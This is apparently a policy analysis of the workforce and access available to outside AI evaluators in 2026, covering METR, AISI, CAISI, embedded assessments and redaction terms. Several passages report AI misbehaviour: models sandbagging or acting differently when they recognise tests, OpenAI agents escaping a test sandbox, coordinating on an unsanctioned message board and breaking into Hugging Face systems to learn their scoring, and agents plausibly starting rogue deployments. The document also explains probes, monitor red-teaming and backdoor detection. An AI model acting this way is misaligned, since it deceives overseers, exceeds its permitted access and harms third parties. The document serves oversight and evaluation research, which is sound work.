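The EU AI Office supervises the most capable models under European law, but there is no published count of its staff who can test them. The Office also contracts METR to help with technical methods for assessing whether developers could lose control of their systems. This adds nobody to the worldwide total because METR's staff are already counted. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore also have institutes, but there is no comparable figure for their testers.

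### What US government testing could do in 2026

The work of CAISI, now called CAISSI, depends on voluntary agreements. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes its remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Staff can run unclassified tests of American and foreign systems, mainly to see whether the systems can help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. Staff can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix the problems they find.

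The centre had trouble keeping staff, including directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the head of the parent institute was filling in, the centre had lost other staff, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political pressure on the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

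From June, CAISI couldn't publish its results because officials had told it to pause public reports while the government put a new executive order on AI into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Budd asked the White House to let the research appear where possible. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had still not resumed publishing. However, NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so either that work came out just before the pause or the pause has exceptions.

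That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the system only days earlier, but Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. Officials could stop a release without consulting the people able to test the model.

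The quality of the tests is harder to judge. Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or the developers may not have credited it, and outsiders can't tell which while publication is paused.

The executive order also gave testing and oversight roles to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA. All three have security experts that CAISI lacks, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA had mostly escaped cuts, though a purge removed its leaders in 2025.

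CAISI may get more money from a bill before Congress that would give it $20 million a year and write its role into law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs closer to $100 million, which would give it slightly more than AISI. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

### The developers' own staff

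The largest gap in the count is the number of people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose job is to test models. No published figure separates them from other safety staff. The roles also overlap, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests will also test whether the training worked.

The mapping of system cards allows a crude guess at how many testers developers employ. It counts 353 evaluations run by developers and 166 run by outsiders, a ratio of 2.1. If every evaluation took the same labour and there were 100 to 200 outside testers, developers would have about 210 to 430. The true figure could well be higher, because outside assessments get only a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams, or lower, if developers have automated more of their testing. These people cannot audit their own employer, but they are the main group outside evaluators might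 recruit from.

### Putting the figures together

The table gives a range for each employer. The upper figures assume that all technical staff test frontier models, and that Apollo, Transluce, SecureBio and Irregular have no more technical staff than METR. The lower figures are the smallest group that a source describes, or five testers where no source describes a group. Redwood's lower figure is zero because its staff may all be doing other research.

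| Employer | All staff | Technical staff | Test frontier models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 40 | About 30 | 11–30 | Team page and contributors to one evaluation, November 2026 |
| Redwood Research | 10–20 | Up to 20 | 0–20 | Inferred from spending in 2024 |
| Apollo, Transluce, SecureBio and Irregular together | No figure | Up to 120 | 20–120 | Assumption |
| UK AISI | 100–150 | 100 or more | 12–100 | Institute's website, undated; press report, May 2026; job advert, September 2026 |
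| CAISI | Under 50 | No figure | 5–50 | Inferred from a comparison with AISI, July 2026 |
| EU AI Office and other national institutes | No figure | No figure | No figure | None |
| **Outside testers, where an estimate is possible** | | | **About 50–320** | Sum of the rows above |
| Developers | No figure | No figure | Perhaps 210–430 | Crude inference from system cards |

Neither end of the 50–320 range is likely. At the low end, AISI would have almost nobody testing models except its red team, and at the high end nobody at any of these organisations would do technical work other than testing. A total between 100 and 200 seems most plausible. The estimate for the four evaluators is the least reliable part, since a company like Irregular that sells its services could easily have outgrown METR. Brundage and colleagues' figure of a few hundred people at specialised evaluators is compatible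 with this total, since it covers more organisations and isn't limited to testers.

### Competition for staff

AISI's advert for a researcher or engineer on its red team offers £65,000 to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The New York Times found that many of AISI's staff had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to work at the institute. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the US government also has trouble hiring people who can test models, because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

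AISI could probably afford to pay its researchers much more, but its pay scale doesn't allow it, so a bigger budget alone wouldn't raise salaries. Someone at the top of the scale costs AISI about £167,000 a year before payroll taxes, including a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base part of the salary. A hundred such people would cost £16.7 million, a quarter of AISI's annual budget.

Nonprofits have more freedom. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, though as a charity it can't offer shares, which make up much of the pay at a fast-growing company. Simplify, a jobs site, summarises a CNBC report that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. If we assume a generous $500,000 a year per person, that would pay for METR's current staff of about 40 for three and a half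 years. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, raised another $40 million in August. These two organisations, at least, may now find it harder to recruit suitable people than to raise money.

There are no published turnover rates, so the evidence on who moves where is limited to individual cases. Several people have moved from developers to evaluators or government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee left to join METR in September 2026. Paul Christiano has moved in both directions, from leading model alignment at OpenAI to heading AI safety at CAISI, and then in 2026 to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

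This list probably exaggerates the flow out of the companies, because senior appointments make the news and a junior evaluator's move to a developer does not. People who change sides, in either direction, don't add to the number who have the skills. That number grows only when people come in from elsewhere, as some do. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team and was 25 in May 2026, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. In its advert, AISI asks for proven ability to run machine-learning experiments on frontier models and to judge whether an experiment supports a claim about safety, but not for a computer science degree or a published paper.

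### The larger pool outside the field

Counting only specialised evaluators and government institutes may miss most of the available talent. Security firms employ people who break into computer systems for a living, consultancies inspect companies' internal controls, and universities have biologists and statisticians. Some of them already test AI, and Curi gives the example of Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* project comes from a network of more than 500 people who study the broader effects of AI systems, more than the top of the range in the table.

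There is good evidence that outsiders can do a lot where they don't need a developer's permission. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined tests on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, many of which outsiders can study. It covered 186 release reports by developers and 248 third-party sources, and the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. In the system cards, by contrast, developers ran more than two thirds of the evaluations. The two studies count different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the apparent shortage of talent comes from limits on access.

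Dividing an audit by skill could also let more of these people take part. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that finding facts about a system and weighing all the evidence about its risks take very different skills, and that the people who attack a company's security needn't work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment. If that is right, an ordinary security firm could check how well a developer guards its model weights, using staff who have never run an AI evaluation. This seems the best argument for a larger pool, because security firms already sell the skills needed.

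It works less well for tests of the model itself. A skilled hacker can build a hard task and tell whether the model solved it, but may not know that the model was given too few tokens or had recognised the test. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, a commercial evaluator, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the prompt. Developers would also struggle to tell which newcomers are good, because evaluators have no accepted credential. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes independent AI evaluation as a growing but young field that does not yet provide the basis for trust that AI needs.

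The larger pool helps most if each team needs only a few people with frontier experience. If each team needs four, and its security, biology and governance specialists come from elsewhere, 100 to 200 testers could staff 25 to 50 teams. If each team needs 11, the number who contributed to METR's November evaluation, they could staff only 9 to 18, even if they all gave up their other work.

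## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Outside teams can test only what a developer agrees to show them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. They grade access to the model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box evaluators send text to the model and read its replies. Grey-box evaluators also see some of the numbers inside it, or can train it further on their own data. White-box evaluators can read and change everything inside it.

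"Black-box" access can mean anything from a customer's chat window to an unreleased model with its filters off, so the table uses seven finer levels. Evaluators don't always progress through them in order. For example, METR wrote its October 2026 review of Anthropic from an internal report alone.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
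| Public interface | The released product, with its filters and usage limits | Can an ordinary user get harmful help from it today? | What the model can do without the filters |
| Limited pre-release interface | An unreleased model, for a few days or weeks | Does it have dangerous abilities that existing tests reveal? | How far those abilities go |
| Version without safeguards | A model that answers harmful requests, with filters off | What could someone do who stole the model or broke its safeguards? | Whether the model is trying its best |
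| Visible reasoning | The raw text the model writes before it answers | Did it fail, refuse, or choose to do badly? | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the evaluator's own data | How much ability does a little training bring out? | Why the model held back |
| Model internals | The numbers the network computes as it works | Does the model recognise tests without mentioning it? | How the company uses and guards the model |
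| Internal documents and staff | Training records, internal results, interviews | Did the company report its own tests fairly? | Whether the documents match what actually runs |

### One question at every level

A model that can break into well-defended networks might fail on purpose when it suspects a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses the field's term for this, "sandbagging". An evaluator who sees a low score then has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

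Outside evaluators can learn very little from the public interface. A low score could come from a filter, a trained refusal, an instruction the developer added to the prompt, or a real lack of ability. Usage limits may also prevent evaluators from running enough attempts to tell a pattern from luck. If they do find an ability this way, customers already have the model.

Evaluators who get access before release can still end up with ambiguous results. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had managed in METR's tests, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities because it didn't have enough harder tasks ready. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied on past trends and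 a little extra information from Anthropic, and METR thought a more confident one would require more time, tests and information. Scores like these show only the minimum a model can do. If Mythos 5 had been holding back, it would have looked somewhat less capable, and METR couldn't have detected this from the scores alone.

Evaluators can check whether safeguards caused a model's low score by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations testing for hacking and biological risks tried models both with and without safeguards. If the version without safeguards does much better, the safeguards were hiding the ability. If both versions fail, the evaluator still can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is underperforming, because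 training a model to comply doesn't necessarily make it perform as well as it can.

A model's written reasoning is the first place to look for why it failed a test. OpenAI let several organisations read this raw text because some cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, might not show up anywhere else. If the model writes that it should get the answer wrong, that confirms sandbagging, but finding nothing suspicious doesn't rule it out, because the model may leave things out.

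Evaluators learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it, but an ordinary interface doesn't allow such edits. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a joint piece with AVERI, describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because they changed the reasoning directly, this is good evidence that suspecting a test made o3 behave better. The experiment measured covert behaviour, not hidden skill, but the same method would work on a hacking test, where evaluators could delete the suspicion and see whether the score goes up.

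In fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model on a small number of correct solutions and then tests it on new tasks, with the aim of making it hard for the model to keep failing. Suppose its score on network intrusion tasks rises from 10% to 60% after 50 examples. Fifty examples are probably too few to teach the skill from scratch, so the model likely had most of it already. If the score doesn't rise, the result is less informative, because the model may lack the skill or the evaluator may have trained it badly. Charnock and colleagues still think fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's ability than questions alone.

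Fine-tuning also takes serious infrastructure. When OpenAI wanted a worst-case estimate for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, it did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results. Their comments led OpenAI to change the procedure, but the reviewers did not run the experiment themselves.

Evaluators can look inside a model for signs of test recognition that don't appear in its text. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these during obvious tests and obviously ordinary requests, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe can then estimate whether the model is treating a new conversation as a test. Anthropic used probes and a related tool on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unspoken test recognition at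 a rate of 6.5% and spoken recognition at 0.8%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed most of it.

When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour also became more common. An outsider able to suppress those signals could run the hacking test twice, once with them suppressed and once without. But there is no known answer to check a probe's reading against. A probe may respond to a conversation that merely resembles a test, and even a correct reading doesn't show that the model is hiding a skill.

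Outside evaluators can learn from documents and staff whether the company got a different result. If its own team scored 60% where the outsiders scored 10%, the outsiders' figure is too low. A developer can share this with little effort. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results, which METR had to take on trust. Evaluators have received more detail in other cases. For its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, METR (2025) obtained extra evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. For a March 2026 review covering Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

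A reader can also spot a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of Anthropic's models automating AI research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review.

All seven levels together let an evaluator compare the fine-tuned model, the edited reasoning, the probe and the company's own results. A sandbagging model would have to escape detection in all four, but even then the evaluator can't prove that a model is hiding nothing.

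### The case against black-box testing

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and co-authors (2024), is the best-known version of this argument. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so whether they find a problem depends heavily on which ones they choose. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and jailbreaks.

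Even grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, can read off the 1-in-10,000 figure after a single query. This works for short answers but is much less useful for a hacking task of several thousand steps, where no single number gives the probability of the dangerous outcome.

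In 2024 the main worry was that evaluators would miss something through bad luck. The argument for giving them more than black-box access has since become stronger, because models can recognize when they are being tested. Apollo and AVERI conclude that evaluators must assume this recognition is always present and affects every black-box result. They propose "access parity", meaning that if a company's own testers relied on fine-tuning, activations or a control that suppresses test recognition, outside testers should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that outside testers don't need it.

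Both organisations would benefit from wider access, and Apollo would benefit directly. Much of their evidence also comes from developers' work on their own models, so it shows what well-equipped staff at those companies can find, but not yet what outsiders would find. In the AuditBench experiments, the most helpful tool for the investigating agent worked on the model's inputs and outputs. Black-box testing is the right method for some questions, such as whether a beginner can get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. The argument for wider access is strongest for sandbagging and backdoors. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would be very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

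### What developers fear

Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and someone with activations and gradients (the signals used to adjust a network in training) might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. An evaluator who finds a way around a safeguard has a method that criminals would want. Accidents also happen during testing, as in AISI's tests in July 2026.

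Trade secrets are a separate problem, because an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that it was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Charnock and colleagues answer most of the security worries with ordinary precautions. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer grey-box tools, and some white-box ones, through an API. Evaluators' accounts can expire automatically, logs can record every file they open, and the most sensitive work can take place in a room at the company. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses safeguards for remote work that protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. *Ensuring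 mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private for their tests to stay valid. Technology that hides each side's secrets from the other exists, but in January 2026 it was still awkward to use and too inefficient for very large computations.

These precautions protect files better than ideas, since nobody can delete what an evaluator has learned. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that readers of such a report couldn't tell a good investigation from a bad one, and that companies could get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She also thinks companies' current claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove,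 and wants outsiders to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Publishing only the conclusion seems acceptable for a simple fact, such as whether a company used a particular dataset, but Cotra's objection seems right for evidence about hidden abilities, which usually needs interpretation.

### Days instead of weeks

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the summer of 2026, some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

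Outside evaluators often also had to share a single interface with a cap on its use. Suppose the cap is 2 million tokens a minute, an invented figure, and each attempt at a hacking task may use up to 50 million, the limit AISI tried in its March study. At that limit, the interface allows about 400 attempts a week. Three teams sharing it equally get about 130 each, so a team with 100 tasks can try most of them only once, which gives little evidence of how reliably a model succeeds.

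Evaluators with little time use tests they already have. They can't design new ones or repeat failed runs, and extra documents are less useful when they have no time to read them. But longer access periods take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in four weeks that the evaluators are testing an outdated version.

Repeated testing during training would ease that conflict. AISI suggested testing whenever a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after major updates. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, also wants earlier tests, because a capable misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release.

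Outside evaluators' access depends mostly on the developer's goodwill. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that it intends to release. It adds deeper access, such as helpful-only models or non-public information, "when the evaluations necessitate it", which leaves the decision largely to OpenAI. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before publication. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work that is particularly valuable near dangerous thresholds, but this description doesn't commit developers to an assessment of every model. Even the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

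Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows and limited interfaces follow from this voluntary arrangement. But Charnock and colleagues found that some recent evaluators could read raw reasoning and had more time.

### Four companies' internal models

In early 2026, METR avoided the pre-release rush by assessing companies instead of individual launches. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company and could disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved. It published the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May.

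METR asked whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). The evidence included METR's own tests, information from the companies, public system cards and a red-teaming exercise by an evaluator embedded at Anthropic.

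METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a determined effort to find and stop them would probably have worked. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The reassuring half of this conclusion is about means, which is what sandbagging would mislead an evaluator about. Raw reasoning helps only if the model writes down what it is doing. The companies' own information and the long-term trends give some protection, because a sandbagging model would also have had to fool its developer without falling visibly below the trend.

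The pilot's terms were better for METR than those of earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain reports for approval. This time no company could veto the industry-wide report, but any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and left, or whether the four would have stayed if METR had found something worse.

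Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made minor edits in response to comments. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced such choices.

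The main finding is unflattering, and these concessions probably did little to soften it. They matter much more for judging which of the four companies is the most careless.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explained why the company considered the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, to be low. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It expected its safeguards to stop catastrophic harm from milder misalignment, but thought them only "somewhat likely" to work if the severe kind did exist. It listed as limitations that the models might have stronger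 covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

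Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July 2026 was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and still has no way to see the examples.

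They could not tell from one document whether those examples were typical, whether the monitors ran as described, or whether a model had concealed an ability from Anthropic's own testers. The last uncertainty is the most serious because their agreement depends on the models' abilities being limited. If a model had sandbagged successfully, the report and their agreement could have been the same.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and reached a similar verdict on a different danger, AI automating AI research. METR agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had taken on the review before Anthropic announced closer access for outside evaluators.

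## Evaluators working inside the developer

METR's October reviewers had only Anthropic's report, so they couldn't tell whether the company's monitors ran as described. Someone working inside the company could check. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this an embedded assessment. It gives independent evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, comparable to the access of employees who do similar risk work or of senior alignment researchers (who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended). The evaluators typically work in the developer's offices, though they could in theory work remotely.

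### What being inside adds

Suppose a company says that a monitoring model reads everything its internal AI agents do and alerts staff to anything harmful. A remote evaluator can read that description and perhaps a sample of the alerts. An embedded evaluator can look for agents that the monitor doesn't cover, test whether it flags harmful behaviour, and find out who read the alerts and what they did about them. Even a monitor that does well in a test can offer little protection if half the agents run outside it or nobody reads its alerts.

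Embedded evaluators can also start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the habit of testing only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have prevented it.

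Working inside the developer also has more mundane advantages. An evaluator who finds something odd can ask the engineer who built the system instead of waiting for a written answer. Evaluators who already know the systems can start sooner after an accident. Sensitive files can also stay in the building, which matters because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

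On-site inspection is common outside AI. Charnock and colleagues cite American rules for banks, nuclear plants and meat producers, as well as international nuclear safeguards. The nuclear rule, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, requires a plant to give its resident inspectors office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. The banking rule, 12 U.S.C. § 481, lets examiners question a bank's officers under oath. But those inspectors work for a government and the company can't turn them away, whereas an AI developer negotiates the terms of access with the evaluator and can decline to renew them.

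Embedding also has drawbacks for the developer. Evaluators on site will come across secrets unrelated to their work, may uncover something embarrassing or illegal, and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take out of the building, and writing cooling-off periods into the contract. If these periods keep evaluators away from the developer's rivals for a while, they protect its secrets but leave fewer people available to audit those rivals.

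### The engagements so far

In the first embedded assessment, which METR reported in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. In both exercises the testers found weaknesses in the monitoring that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic had fixed some of those in its system by the time METR published, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

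These results are encouraging about what a few skilled people can do, but less so about the companies, whose own security staff had much more time to find the same problems.

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating what the agents had done and why. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how their test was scored. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had written about their motives, but they couldn't test a suspected motive by repeating the situation with one detail changed.

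OpenAI's four assessors from November are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table lists their agreements alongside the earlier engagements.

| Evaluator and host | Team and length | Scope | Access | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, published March | 1 person, 3 weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Part of the live monitoring system | New weaknesses, some since fixed |
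| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Size not published; 6 days on site | The Hugging Face break-in | No queries to the model, no direct view of infrastructure data | An account of how the agents cooperated and why |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | How far AI speeds up AI research | Internal data, private risk report, about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast as before; most of the strongest evidence redacted |
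| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, published October | 2 people, 3 weeks | Monitoring for misaligned behaviour | The internal monitoring system | New weaknesses |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 people, ongoing | Risk assessments | "Employee-like" | No separate report so far |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | 6 people, 4 months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | None yet; a dispute over scope |
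| METR at OpenAI, agreed November | Not published | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a second monitoring test planned | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | None yet |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Size not published; 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | None yet |
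| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed November | Not published | Model internals during training | Model internals | None yet |

The finished work took very little labour. The two monitoring tests took 3 and 6 person-weeks, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took about 28, for a total of about 37. The six-day investigation added a little more. If all six of Apollo's people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, nearly three times the total for those three engagements.

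Goodfire's agreement differs from the others. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it hardly counts as an outside check on the company.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, model alignment, and the security controls and permissions that limit what agents can do. OpenAI's November agreements concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None seems to be mainly about security controls, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened because agents got around restrictions on their internet access.

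### Employee-like access, promised and signed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, so that outsiders could verify that it followed its stated safety practices. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

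On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

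OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on what each evaluation needs, its assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. This is a lot more than outsiders used to get, but OpenAI is promising less than an employee's access.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI. They can read raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents. OpenAI vets the staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and must approve them in advance.

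If a Transluce evaluator reads a transcript in which a model deceives a user and wants to see the training data that might have taught it to, Transluce has to ask OpenAI, which decides whether to share the data. An OpenAI researcher working on the same problem could probably just look. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant evaluators' requests by default and give a specific reason whenever they refuse. Transluce did secure the right to publish which requests it made, which ones OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

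Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Altman said on the day of the announcement that outside opinions on the safety of these systems would become increasingly important. The researchers weren't disputing that, so his statement doesn't answer their complaint.

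Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. The company presents the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and doesn't mention the pledge, which he takes as a sign that it may be retreating from it. He still welcomes the programme because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

OpenAI's best defence is that it calls the agreements a first phase. It and Transluce have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though the details aren't final. "Employee-level" is also a vague term, because at a company with strict internal security many employees see only their own projects. But if the comparison is with employees who assess the same risks, Transluce's own description of its access shows that, as of early December, OpenAI had not given Transluce what Altman promised.

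Anthropic's record doesn't perfectly match its language either. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for its August to October assessment. That assessment began before the pledge, so it provides little evidence about whether the six METR employees with access since October can see what Anthropic's own safety staff see.

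### What evaluators can publish

A redaction right lets the developer remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. Charnock and colleagues think developers should have this right, but only for sensitive information. They also think the evaluator should keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. In practice, the terms vary.

| | METR at Anthropic, November report | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
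|---|---|---|---|
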